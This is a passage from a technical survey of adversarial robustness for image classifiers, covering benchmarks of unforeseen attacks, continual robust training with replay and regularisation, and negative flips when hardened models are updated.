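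Joint training can also fail. *Time Is All It Takes* (2026) tested it on spiking neural networks, which process timed pulses, using attacks that shift the pulses' timing. The best network hardened under a single budget had a clean accuracy of 68.75%, and attacks on it succeeded 20.09% of the time. Joint training with the average objective cut clean accuracy to 37.50% without reducing attack success. With the maximum objective, clean accuracy fell to 15.97% and attack success rose to 27.78%.

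### Attacks the network has never seen

Joint training requires a list of families in advance, and a real attacker may use one that isn't on it. Kaufmann and colleagues built a benchmark for this case, with 19 attacks that aren't limited by pixel norms. The main score is the average accuracy under eight of them, and defenders may not train on any of the eight. These are the results for three versions of the same ImageNet network, a ResNet-50:

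| Attack | Ordinary | Hardened, l-infinity 8/255 | Hardened, l2 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 0.0% | 38.9% | 34.1% |
| JPEG | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Elastic warp | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Wood-grain rings | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Glitch (shifted colour bars) | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Kaleidoscope (coloured polygons) | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Pixelation | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
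| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Gabor noise (striped texture) | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Average of the eight | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

Some protection carries over, but an attacker who can choose among the eight attacks would leave either hardened network with less than 1% accuracy, because each falls below 1% under its worst single attack. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend l2 training as the stronger baseline, but its whole advantage here comes from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the l-infinity network averages 10.4% accuracy and the l2 network 10.2%.

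Large modern networks do better on this benchmark even without adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large averaged 19.2%, although the l-infinity and JPEG attacks each reduced it to 0.0%. The top score was 27.7%, for DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from a very large set of unlabelled images. That score may be too high because the benchmark's attacks all rely on PGD. DINOv2 seemed to keep 15.3% under l-infinity PGD, but AutoAttack's stronger searches reduced this to 0.0%.

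Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, ran a broader test on CIFAR-10, with 16 hardened models and nine attack types at 20 strengths each. The nine types were the three norms, StAdv, elastic warps, ReColor, two JPEG attacks and LPIPS. To allow for the fact that some attacks are harder to resist than others, they scored each model against a specialist:

score = 100 × (model's accuracy under the attack) / (accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack).

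The best average score over all the attacks was 67.76, but the best score under a model's worst attack was 3.30. A model with 2% accuracy where the specialist has 60% would score about that. The 2024 position paper quotes the 3.30 as 3.3% robustness, but the accuracy must be lower, because no specialist is perfect. All 16 models therefore did worse under their worst attack than random guessing among ten classes, which would get 10%.

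A minimum over 180 attacks is a harsh test, especially since the l-infinity budgets reached about three times the usual one and no model had trained on all nine types. But the attacks that produced these scores were possible to resist, since a score of 3.30 means that the specialist's accuracy was about 30 times as high. Warps were generally the hardest to defend against, and no model averaged more than 38.48 on elastic warps or 50.35 on StAdv.

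Remedies that help within one attack family didn't reliably help against new families. In experiments with perceptual training, which limits the attacker by LPIPS distance, Dai and colleagues found that smaller networks generally scored higher than larger ones. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average to 69.14 and left the worst-case score about the same.

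Talluri more recently evaluated leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench under several norms and also reports a large gap, with worst-case robustness 23.5 points below average robustness.

### Whether such attacks are realistic

An adversarial example can be plainly visible, like coloured polygons drawn over a photograph, as long as it keeps its meaning to a person. Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether altered images keep their meaning by paying people to label clean and altered images, taking the majority vote of four raters per image. The raters were right on 95.4% of clean images and 91.2% of altered ones. The glitch attack was the exception, at 80.2%, and the raters judged 16.0% of its images too corrupted or ambiguous to label, so some of the networks' errors under that attack are excusable.

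The visibility of an attack matters if a person checks each picture, but often nobody does. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of advertisers who change pixels in their ads to get past ad blockers. Visibility is also hardly an objection to slight warps and colour shifts, which people may not notice.

A more serious question is whether a real attacker could carry out the search. When the snow, polygons and other distortions were random instead of optimised, the ordinary ResNet-50 kept an average accuracy of 55.2%, compared with 1.6% under attack. An attacker without access to the weights also does much less damage. Images built on a ResNet-50 lowered a small vision transformer's accuracy from 78.5% to about 60%, while a direct attack lowered it to 6.5%. So these benchmarks mostly measure the danger from someone who has the model's weights or a close substitute, and are a poor guide to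 accuracy in bad weather. An owner worried only about real snow would probably do better without hardening, since the hardened networks kept just 40.6% and 43.2% under the random distortions.

### Defences for families nobody has listed

One way to prepare for unknown attacks is to train on a family broad enough to include most of them. Perceptual adversarial training is meant to do this using LPIPS, which measures the distance between a trained network's internal activations on the original and altered images. This distance matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel norms do. Networks trained this way have some resistance to StAdv, ReColor and pixel-norm attacks, even though none of these were used in training.

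*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) proposes variation regularisation, which adds a penalty when the network gives different scores to two permitted alterations of the same image. Suppose "cat" scores 3 under one alteration and 1 under another, and both scores are enough for the right answer. Ordinary adversarial training pushes the lower score up, while the penalty also pushes the two scores together. If the scores barely vary across the known alterations, they may also not change abruptly just beyond them, though nothing guarantees this.

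Kaufmann and colleagues tested both methods on 100 ImageNet classes:

| Training | Clean | Average under the eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7% | 3.2% |
| l-infinity | 79.7% | 17.5% |
| l2 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| Perceptual | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| Perceptual with variation regularisation | 69.4% | 29.5% |

Perceptual training beat l2 training by only 1.2 points, though with better clean accuracy. Adding variation regularisation raised the score by 3.3 points but lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points. The same combination has the best worst-case score in *MultiRobustBench*, 3.30. The three models with the best worst-case scores there also have the lowest clean accuracies of the 16, at about 72%.

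Some simpler methods gained more on CIFAR-10. Adding PixMix, which randomly edits training images, to l-infinity training at 4/255 raised average accuracy under the eight attacks from 37.3% to 45.1%, and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. Training jointly on three norms with a learned noise generator reached an average of 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for l-infinity training alone. Training with 50 million synthetic images reached 51.5% without adding any new attack family. But these averages don't show how a network would do against an attacker who picks the most damaging of the eight attacks.

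Dai and colleagues conclude in the position paper that a single model is unlikely to resist every current and future type of attack. They argue that a defence should therefore include a quick way to update the deployed model when a new type appears.

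## Retraining a deployed model against a new attack

When someone publishes a new kind of attack, the owner of a deployed classifier can update the model or train a new one on every known attack. Updating is faster, but training on the new attack can undo the model's resistance to earlier ones. If the owner trains a new model instead, the deployed one stays vulnerable until the new one is ready.

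### What counts as recovery

The usual definition of robustness leaves no room for updates. If an attack raises the error above some limit, the defender has lost. In their 2024 position paper, Dai and colleagues propose a broader goal called adversarial resilience. In computer security, resilience means the ability to recover from a disruption. A resilient defence has to meet four conditions:

- The error under attacks seen before stays below a limit δₖ.
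- When a new attack appears, the error stays below a looser limit δᵤ.
- Within a time Δt, an updated model brings the error under all attacks, old and new, back below δₖ.
- The error on clean images always stays below a limit of its own.

They also define an easier problem, continual adaptive robustness, in which the defender learns how the new attack works, for example from a research paper, and can generate as many altered images as training requires. Under resilience, the defender sees only the altered images that attackers have sent.

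The later paper by Dai and colleagues, from 2025, works on the easier problem. It writes K(t) for the set of attacks that the defender knows at time t, and measures a model h by its average loss under whichever known attack is worst for each image:

L(h, t) = E [ max over P ∈ K(t) of ℓ(h(P(x)), y) ].

If the loss ℓ counts mistakes, L is 100% minus the union accuracy. L may rise to δᵤ for a grace period of Δt after the defender discovers a new attack, but must otherwise stay below δₖ.

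Suppose the owner of a CIFAR-10 classifier sets the two limits at 50% and 80% error and the grace period at one week. The classifier has been hardened against l2 changes and has an error of 30% under them. On Monday the owner reads about StAdv, the warping attack. Until the following Monday, the error under the worse of the two attacks may be as high as 80%, and after that it must be below 50% again. An ordinary l2-hardened classifier would break the 80% limit immediately, because it gets about 98% of warped images wrong.

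The limits also become harder to meet over time, because K(t) only grows and adding an attack to the set cannot lower a given model's worst-case error.

One simple strategy is to retrain from scratch whenever K(t) grows, which gives fairly good models but needs a long grace period. Another is to deploy a single model trained to resist unforeseen attacks. This needs no updates, but the owner has to tolerate a high error permanently.

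### Training on the newest attack alone

Dai and colleagues propose a compromise called continual robust training. The defender hardens a model once against the attacks known at the start, then fine-tunes it (trains it a little further, usually in small steps) each time a new attack appears. In their experiments, the initial training takes 100 epochs and each update takes 10, at a much lower learning rate. *Learning to Verify* (2026), a paper on detecting adversarial images, still cites this method as the way to deal with evolving attackers without repeatedly rebuilding the model.

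Their main experiment uses a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. The defender at first knows only about l2 changes, then learns of StAdv, l-infinity changes and ReColor, the colour-shifting attack, in that order. The table gives accuracies in percent when each update uses only the newest attack. The last column is the union accuracy over the attacks known by then.

| Latest training | Clean | l2 | StAdv | l-infinity | ReColor | Union, known |
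|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 (initial) | 91.17 | 69.70 | 2.08 | 28.41 | 44.94 | 69.70 |
| StAdv | 80.89 | 45.45 | 54.50 | 6.09 | 41.98 | 41.05 |
| l-infinity | 87.99 | 70.53 | 11.17 | 41.63 | 63.46 | 7.95 |
| ReColor | 90.41 | 66.47 | 3.93 | 29.60 | 69.03 | 2.49 |

The first update raises accuracy against warps (StAdv) from 2.08% to 54.5%, but lowers accuracy under l2 changes by 24 points. The second update removes most of the new resistance to warps, and after the third, accuracy against them is 3.93%, almost back where it started. An attacker with all four methods can then still fool the model on more than 97% of images.

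Retraining a network on a new attack can make it less robust to earlier ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it is a familiar problem in continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another. The training loss doesn't penalize the network for losing an ability that the current images don't require, so the weights shift to fit the newest attack.

An update doesn't lower accuracy under every earlier attack, though. Accuracy under l2 recovered from 45.45% to 70.53% during the l-infinity update, which included no l2 images. Training on one kind of small colour change helps against the other, at least at these budgets. It doesn't help against warps, and the same update cut accuracy under StAdv by 43 points. The damage an update does therefore depends on which attacks came before it, and an owner who re-tested only against l2 would have concluded that the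 second update did no harm.

### Replaying the old attacks

The obvious remedy for forgetting is replay, or including the old attacks in each update. Under continual adaptive robustness, the defender still has the code for every earlier attack and can rerun it on the training images using the current weights, so there is no need to store old altered images. Dai and colleagues point out that this makes forgetting less of a limitation here than in most continual learning, where the old data may be gone.

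The experiments test two kinds of replay. One uses the maximum objective from joint training, which trains on each image under its most damaging known attack. The other picks one attack at random for each batch, with probability proportional to the attack's recent average loss. If that loss is 0.5 under l2 and 1.0 under StAdv, each batch has a one-third chance of using l2 and a two-thirds chance of using StAdv. This sampling rule comes from a 2022 method by Croce and Hein for pixel-norm attacks.

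Both kinds work far better than training on the newest attack alone. After the whole sequence, the network updated with sampled replay had 44.81% accuracy under StAdv and 29.44% union accuracy. With the maximum objective, the figures were 57.53% and 36.02%.

The maximum objective gets slower as the list of attacks grows. Its three updates took 4.00, 5.62 and 8.45 hours, while updates with sampled replay took 2.27 to 2.40 hours each. An owner who expects many more attacks may prefer sampling, even though it is less thorough.

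Replay doesn't prevent union accuracy from falling as the list of attacks grows. With the maximum objective, it fell from 51.32% after the StAdv update to 35.18% after the l-infinity update. Forgetting can't explain much of that drop, because accuracy under StAdv only fell from 58.67% to 56.68%. The l-infinity attack is harder to resist at the usual budget. Even a network of this type hardened against that attack alone was only 51.44% accurate under it.

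Replay seems to help with language models too. In *DARWIN* (2026), a guard model retrained on a growing pool of attack strategies kept its resistance to the earlier ones.

### Limiting how far the scores can move

Dai and colleagues also try to make the network easier to update in the first place. They start from a bound on how different a model's losses under two attacks can be. Let h(x) be the list of scores, or logits, that the model computes for image x, and let C₁(x) and C₂(x) be the images that each attack may produce from x. If L₁ is the larger of the two losses, then with high probability

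L₁ − L₂ ≤ M · average of [ max over C₁(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ + max over C₂(x) of ‖h(x″) − h(x)‖ ] + D.

The two terms in the brackets measure how far each attack can move the scores from their values on the clean image. M measures how fast the loss can change as the scores change. D accounts for having only a sample of images, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

The proof compares the worst images that the two attacks can find from the same clean image. Their losses differ by at most M times the distance between their scores. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most the sum of the distances from each image's scores to the clean image's scores. Averaging over images and adding the sampling error gives the bound.

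For example, suppose a clean picture of a cat scores 5 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". An l2 attack changes the scores to 4 and 2, and a warp changes them to 2 and 4, so the scores move by distances of 1.41 and 4.24. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the losses are 0.13 under the l2 attack and 2.13 under the warp, a gap of 2.0. For this loss M is 1.41, so the bound is 8.0. If the network were half as sensitive to both attacks, the warped picture would score 3.5 for "cat" and 2.5 for "dog", and the network would still classify it as a cat. The gap would fall to 0.26 and the bound to 4.0.

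So the bound is loose, and there are other reasons not to rely on it too heavily. It compares two attacks on one model, whereas forgetting is a difference between a model before and after an update, and Dai and colleagues say that their theory doesn't cover forgetting. The bound also limits the gap between the losses but not their level. A network that gave every picture the same scores would have no gap but would be useless. And a defender who doesn't yet know the second attack can directly reduce only the first of the two movements.

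The penalty they derive from the bound is called adversarial l2 regularisation. It adds to the training loss

λ · average of [ max over C(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ],

where C is the attack in use for that batch and λ sets the strength. (The l2 in the name refers to the distance between scores, so the penalty works with any kind of attack.) It is close to the TRADES penalty, which compares output probabilities instead of scores. To save time, training searches for the largest movement with a single step.

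The penalty made a large difference before any update had taken place. Dai and colleagues repeated the initial l2 training with λ at 1:

| Initial training | Clean | l2 | StAdv | l-infinity | ReColor | Union of all four | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 91.17 | 69.70 | 2.08 | 28.41 | 44.94 | 1.24 | 8.68 |
| With penalty | 89.43 | 69.84 | 48.23 | 34.00 | 65.46 | 31.27 | 17.17 |

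The second network was not trained on warped images, yet it classified almost half of them correctly. This reduces δᵤ, the error an owner has to tolerate until the update is ready. However, the result depends a lot on the setting. In a separate comparison with λ at 0.5, accuracy under StAdv was only 17.44%.

A penalty that uses random noise instead of a search takes less compute. In initial training, it also helped against unseen attacks. Over twelve attacks, it raised the union accuracy of an l2-hardened network from 0.10% to 6.23%, slightly more than the adversarial penalty did at the strength tested. During updates, however, the noise penalty lowered union accuracy for many of the 144 pairs of a first and a second attack that Dai and colleagues tried on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The adversarial penalty raised union accuracy for most pairs, by up to 8.66 points, but reduced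 clean accuracy.

### Whether to fine-tune or start again

The next table compares the networks at the end of the CIFAR-10 sequence. The "worst attack" rows use the maximum objective, and the last column gives the time for the final round of training, after the defender learned of ReColor.

| Method | StAdv | Union of all four | Hours, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 3.93% | 2.49% | 3.11 |
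| Newest attack only, with penalty | 25.77% | 19.20% | 4.24 |
| Sampled replay | 44.81% | 29.44% | 2.34 |
| Sampled replay, with penalty | 58.50% | 34.92% | 3.35 |
| Replay, worst attack | 57.53% | 36.02% | 8.45 |
| From scratch, worst attack | 52.30% | 37.44% | 61.09 |

The penalty slows forgetting, but it is not a substitute for replay. Union accuracy was 10 points higher with sampled replay alone than with the penalty alone.

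Dai and colleagues emphasise the comparison between sampled replay with the penalty, which reached 34.92% union accuracy, and training from scratch, which reached 37.44%. The updated network took 26.86 hours to train (17.17 for the initial training and 9.69 for the three updates), while the scratch network took 61.09 hours. The updated network also had higher clean accuracy, 87.62% against 84.3%, and higher average accuracy over the four attacks, 58.85% against 54.18%. Lengthening each update from 10 to 25 epochs raised the updated network's union accuracy to 36.83%.

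These hours are approximate. The paper's appendix lists 55.54 hours for the scratch network and 11.15 for the regularised initial training. The scratch times also include training only up to the best epoch, while the fine-tuning times cover the whole update. Continual training is more than twice as fast by either set of figures.

The difference is larger than that for an owner who retrains from scratch after each new attack is discovered, because 61.09 hours is the training time for only the last of four models. Dai and colleagues estimate that training all four takes 44 hours, against about 17 for fine-tuning without the penalty, but their estimate fits only the fastest scratch method, which picks attacks at random and ends with a union accuracy of 30.76%. With the maximum objective, the times listed in the appendix add up to about 167 hours. Only the last round counts towards the grace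 period, and it takes 3.35 hours with an update or two and a half days from scratch.

Plain replay with the maximum objective compares better with sampled replay with the penalty than the headline comparison suggests. Including initial training, it took 26.75 hours, about the same as sampled replay with the penalty, and its final union accuracy was about one point higher. The advantage of the penalty is that the owner does the extra initial training before deployment, and the three updates then take 9.69 hours instead of 18.07.

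The three updates raised the regularised network's union accuracy over all four attacks from 31.27%, when it had trained against only one of them, to 34.92%. In between, the StAdv update cut the figure to 15.29%, because accuracy under l-infinity fell from 34.00% to 15.36%. This drop doesn't count under the definition because the defender hadn't yet learned of l-infinity attacks, but real attackers might already have known about them.

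The results of the comparison differ on other datasets and with the attacks in a different order. Dai and colleagues also ran the attacks in the order l-infinity, StAdv, ReColor, l2. The table gives final union accuracies in percent, with 10-epoch updates.

| Dataset | First attack | From scratch | Replay, worst attack | Sampled replay | Sampled replay, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l2 | 37.44 | 36.02 | 29.44 | 34.92 |
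| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | 37.44 | 41.48 | 37.23 | 38.24 |
| ImageNette | l2 | 55.31 | 41.40 | 36.31 | 42.62 |
| ImageNette | l-infinity | 55.31 | 54.19 | 50.55 | 51.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | l2 | 18.74 | 14.55 | 10.57 | 8.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity | 19.15 | 18.61 | 15.83 | 15.96 |

Training from scratch did better than updating on ImageNette and CIFAR-100 in both orders. When the sequence began with l2, training from scratch beat the best update by about 13 points on ImageNette and four on CIFAR-100. In that order, the penalty lowered union accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 10.57% to 8.11%. Dai and colleagues think this is because resisting several attacks on 100 classes is already very hard for this network.

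The order of the attacks mattered more than the penalty. Every updating method reached a higher union accuracy when l-infinity came first, and with that order, replay with the maximum objective beat training from scratch by four points on CIFAR-10. Two orders are too few to establish why, but one possible reason is that l-infinity is the hardest of the four attacks for these networks, so training on it for the full 100 epochs may help. An owner who already knows of several attacks can choose which to start with, and Dai and colleagues call that choice an open question. They also say it is unclear whether fine-tuning or training from scratch is better in general.

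A sensible owner could do both, deploying a quick update within hours and replacing it some days later with a model trained from scratch if that model tests better. These figures are all totals over the test set, and even when the total rises, an updated model can misclassify particular attacked images that the old model classified correctly.

### What the defender has to know

Continual robust training assumes that the defender can run the new attack. Other methods assume less about the attack, but they are usually tested against a weaker or less informed attacker.

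In *Defense without Forgetting*, Zhou and Hua (2024) assume that the old altered images are no longer available, perhaps for legal or privacy reasons. Their method, AIR, needs only the new attack's images and a copy of the previous model. It alters the new images further, either by adding random noise and then rotating, cropping or partly erasing them, or by blending two of them. It then trains the new model to match the previous model's outputs on these images. The idea is that every altered picture of a cat lies fairly close to the original, so keeping the old outputs near the new images should also keep them for the old attacks.

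On CIFAR-10, Zhou and Hua trained a network first on PGD and then on FGSM. Its final accuracy under PGD was 17.14% with plain retraining and 43.00% with AIR, about the same as the 42.56% from training on both attacks at once. But PGD is a stronger attack from the same family as FGSM, so a network that resists PGD does not need the second round of training. Some of the accuracy lost under plain retraining may also come from the sudden collapse that single-step training can cause, rather than from forgetting. It is doubtful that AIR would work across families, since most warped images lie far outside the region that small pixel changes can reach. *SHIELD* (2025) adds that Zhou and Hua tried only two or three attacks in a row, so it is unclear whether AIR would work on longer sequences. In Zhou and Hua's formal set-up, the defender also knows at test time which attack produced an image.

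In *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024) train a network on one attack per stage, using 1,000 altered CIFAR-10 images with their labels, and let it store 1,000 images for replay. To choose which images to store, they make several edited copies of each one, for example by shifting the colours or cutting out a patch, and check how often the network gives them the same label. If three of four copies get the same label, the image has an uncertainty of 0.25. They sort the images by uncertainty and keep a sample spread evenly from the most certain to the least. A second term in the loss keeps the new model's outputs close to the previous model's.

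Compared with learning the attacks one by one without these additions, the method raised accuracy under five attacks by 3 to 7 points, and clean accuracy from 60.52% to 81.92%. Its 78.35% accuracy under PGD can't be compared with the figures on RobustBench, which are all lower, because this test was a black-box one. Plain PGD training scored 78.04% in the same test, though such networks score only around 50% under white-box attacks. Quadrupling the attack budget from 8/255 to 32/255 lowered the new method's accuracy under 20-step PGD by less than two points. By the checks Athalye and colleagues proposed, such a small drop suggests that the attacks in the test were weak. They were also all l-infinity attacks, so the experiment covers only new algorithms within one family.

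*Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to resilience, because its defender may never learn how an attack works. The defender gets just ten altered images per class, with correct labels, which might come from web crawlers, a security team or users of the model. The original classifier stays as it is, and a second network handles altered images, with a new set of outputs for each new attack. In CIFAR-10, the classes are numbered from 0 to 9, and cats are class 3. A cat altered by the second new attack becomes class 23, and the program takes the last digit to get back to "cat". The defender trains only the newest outputs on the new images. To protect the older outputs, it stores one average feature vector for each class under each attack, and no images.

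A third, small network sets how much weight the other two get for each image, which keeps clean accuracy high. On 100 ImageNet classes, clean accuracy was 88.1%, compared with 89.8% for the original classifier. In a CIFAR-10 test, removing the small network lowered it from 95.8% to 55.9%.

On CIFAR-10, average accuracy across all attacks so far fell from 94.5% to 78.2% after eight more attacks, including some that alter only a few pixels. A version with plentiful examples and a separate network for each attack ended at 95.2%, so most of the decline seems to come from the limits on data and storage. Accuracy against unseen attacks rose as the system adapted to more attacks, and levelled off at about 89% after 30 simulated attacks. The unseen attacks were all l-infinity attacks, so this result is little evidence of how the system would perform against new families.

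The method's main weakness is its assumption that the attacker knows the original classifier's design and training data but doesn't know that a defence exists. An attacker who knew about the defence could target the small network. If that network mistook an altered image for a clean one, the image would go to the original classifier, which has almost no resistance. Earlier defences that relied on detecting altered images failed against attacks of this kind.

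A newer method has a similar weak point. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) keeps CLIP, a large pre-trained image model, unchanged and adds small expert modules to it. Each new attack gets its own router, a single layer that decides which experts to use. The defender knows the type of attack only during training, so once the model is in use, another component has to pick the router for each image. To train that component without old images, the defender stores the average and spread of the features under each attack and draws artificial examples from them. After training on seven attacks on ImageNet, accuracy under each was between 60.7% and 64.1%, compared with 54.8% to 57.7% for self-evolving training. An attacker who could steer images to the wrong router might reduce accuracy much further.

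| Method | What the defender gets from a new attack | What the defender keeps from old ones |
|---|---|---|
| Continual robust training | A procedure to run on any image | All earlier procedures |
| AIR | Altered training images | The previous model |
| Self-evolving training | 1,000 labelled images | 1,000 images and the previous model |
| Continual Adversarial Defense | Ten labelled images per class | One average feature vector per class and attack |
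| Defence routing | Altered training images, with the type of attack | Routers, experts and feature statistics |

Someone always has to notice an attack before a model can be retrained against it, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper. A defender can read about a published attack, but if the attacker keeps the method secret, the defender would need to detect the altered images through monitoring and work out how to produce more of them. The grace period in their definition starts only when the defender discovers the attack. If an attack goes unnoticed for 30 days, a 3.35-hour update ends the exposure after 30.1 days, while retraining from scratch, which takes 61.09 hours, ends it after 32.5 days. The faster method shortens the total by about 7%, so an owner who expects secret attacks may gain more from better monitoring than from faster retraining.

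## What a retrained model can lose

An update can raise a model's average accuracy and still make it misclassify inputs it used to get right. Suppose a new version classifies 200 more test images correctly than the old one. It may have fixed 200 mistakes and made no new ones, or it may have fixed 500 and made 300 new ones. Software engineers call these new mistakes regressions, and they matter to anyone who relied on the answers that used to be correct.

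### Negative flips

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, use the term negative flip for an input that the old model classifies correctly and the new model gets wrong. The negative flip rate is

NFR = (1/N) · Σ 1[ old(xᵢ) = yᵢ and new(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ ].

N is the number of test images, old(xᵢ) and new(xᵢ) are the labels that the old and new models give to image xᵢ, and yᵢ is the correct label. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A positive flip is a mistake that the update fixes.

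Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, extended the idea to attacks. A robustness negative flip is an image on which the old model resisted the attack and the new model does not:

RNF = (1/N) · Σ 1[ old(xᵢ′) = yᵢ and new(xᵢ″) ≠ yᵢ ].

Here xᵢ′ is the altered image that the attack finds against the old model, and xᵢ″ is the one it finds against the new model. The tester has to run the attack against both models, because an alteration that fools one may not fool the other.

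Suppose an update raises robust accuracy from 60% to 65% on 10,000 test images, with these results:

| | New model resists | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model resists | 5,700 | 300 | 6,000 |
| Old model fails | 800 | 3,200 | 4,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 3,500 | 10,000 |

The gain of five points is the difference between the 8% of images that gained protection and the 3% that lost it. That 3% is one in twenty of the images the old model protected. The 60% and the 65% alone are compatible with a loss of anywhere from 0% to 35%. If the two models' failures were unrelated, the loss would be about 21% (60% × 35%).

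Whether the 300 images matter depends on the attacker. An attacker who can use any picture already had 4,000 to choose from. But one who needs to get a particular input past the model, such as a malicious program, may have had no way to do so until the update, and trying again after each release takes very little effort. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) calls this problem security regression. It is serious on Android, where a fairly small number of malware families dominate for years and new variants of them keep appearing.

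### Flips between hardened classifiers

Angioni and colleagues took seven hardened CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and attacked each on 2,000 test images with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy ranged from 55.85% to 63.30%. They treated every pair as an update in which the owner replaces one network with the other.

Even when the new network was more robust on average, roughly 2% to 6% of the images lost their protection. In one case, replacing Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network with one pre-trained on other data raised robust accuracy by only 0.9 points, from 58.45% to 59.35%. In that swap, 126 images lost protection, a flip rate of 6.30%, while 144 gained it. Another swap raised robust accuracy by 7.45 points, but 65 images still lost protection.

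Some of these flips may not be real. Angioni and colleagues searched for damaging alterations with only one attack from AutoAttack, the gradient attack with an automatic step size. The full AutoAttack gives Rice and colleagues' network a robust accuracy about five points lower. If the search misses an alteration that fools the old network but finds one that fools the new network, the image counts as a loss even though the old network could be fooled on it too.

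The experiment also covers only swaps between separately trained networks. Fine-tuning can do far more damage if it leaves out earlier attacks. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned a network on l-infinity changes alone, its accuracy under warps fell by 43 points, so at least 43% of the images went from correctly to incorrectly classified under that attack.

### A penalty for lost protection

Yan and colleagues proposed training the new model to imitate the old one, especially on images the old one got right. Their method, positive-congruent training, adds a penalty for differences between the two models' scores. It uses only unaltered images, so it was not designed to preserve robustness.

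Robustness-congruent adversarial training, the method of Angioni and colleagues, applies a similar penalty to altered images. It assumes that the owner already has a more robust network to deploy, and fine-tunes a copy of it to minimise

Σ max over x′ of { γ · L(f(x′), y) + α · D(f(x′), f_src(x′)) + β · 1[old(x′) = y] · D(f(x′), f_old(x′)) }.

In this formula, f is the network in training, f_src is the more robust network it started from, and f_old is the deployed network. L is the usual loss, D is half the squared distance between two lists of scores, and the weights α, β and γ add up to 1. The α term keeps f close to f_src. The β term pulls f towards f_old, but only on altered images that f_old classifies correctly.

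Suppose the deployed network gives an altered picture of a cat a score of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", while the new network gives it 1 and 2. D is then ½ × (2² + 1²), or 2.5. With β at 0.4, this adds 1.0 to the loss. If the deployed network had also classified the picture as "dog", the β term would be zero and would not penalize the new network for differing from it.

This test of the deployed network is rather lenient because it checks only one altered image, which the search chose for doing badly on the new network's objective. The deployed network might still fail on another alteration of the same image, so the penalty can preserve behaviour that was never real protection.

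Angioni and colleagues tried the method on ten swaps that improved both clean and robust accuracy but had flip rates above 3%. They fine-tuned for 12 epochs with a single-step attack. They compared the method with the plain swap, with positive-congruent training and with a version of it that uses altered images. The table gives averages over the ten swaps, in percent.

| Update | Clean error | Negative flips | Robust error | Robustness negative flips |
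|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain swap | 12.1 | 2.9 | 39.2 | 4.9 |
| Positive-congruent | 7.4 | 1.3 | 54.3 | 16.0 |
| Positive-congruent, altered images | 9.5 | 1.7 | 43.6 | 7.1 |
| Robustness-congruent | 10.4 | 1.9 | 39.5 | 4.7 |

Fine-tuning on unaltered images undid much of the hardening, raising robust error to as much as 84.05%. An owner who tested only clean accuracy would have chosen this method, since it had the lowest clean error and the fewest ordinary flips.

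The robustness-congruent method reduced ordinary flips by a third with almost no loss of robustness, but it hardly reduced the flips it was designed to prevent. Compared with a plain swap, it lowered the rate of those flips by an average of 0.18 percentage points, or about four images in 2,000, and in three of the ten updates the rate went up. Angioni and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces the problem but doesn't fully prevent it.

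They also proved that a limit on flips need not make learning slower. As the number of training images n grows, the learned model approaches the best one that respects the limit. The gap shrinks like 1/√n, the usual rate, so four times as many images would halve it. The proof assumes that the training images are independent of the old model, but in these experiments both versions learned from the same images. It also doesn't show how good the best model within the limit would be.

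Later methods mostly concern ordinary accuracy. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with updates that add new classes. Such updates tend to shrink the margin between the right class's score and the scores of other classes, so the method tries to preserve the old margins. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes two other approaches. One trains the new model under a cap on the flip rate. The other keeps the old model running and, for each input, chooses between the two models' answers or combines them.

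Keeping the old model alongside the new one could work well for a malware detector. If the program blocks any file that either version flags, an attacker has to fool both, so the update can't remove any protection. The disadvantage is more false alarms, which increase with every version kept. If each version wrongly flags 1% of harmless files, the pair may flag up to 2%.

### Testing against every past attack

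To find lost protection before release, the owner has to run regression tests, which for a hardened model means running every past attack again on the new version. Saved adversarial images are a useful first check, but they aren't enough, because they were made to fool a different model and a direct attack on the new version usually does more damage.

These tests can take more computation than the update itself. Running ten attacks of 100 steps each on 10,000 images takes up to 10 million forward and backward passes, while a ten-epoch update on 50,000 images with a ten-step attack takes about 5.5 million. The tester can reduce the work by dropping an image as soon as an attack on it succeeds, but each newly discovered attack adds another test.

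Small test sets can easily miss rare flips. If 300 randomly chosen samples show no flips, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence). It therefore makes sense to set a separate limit for each attack and keep a list of critical inputs on which no flip is acceptable.

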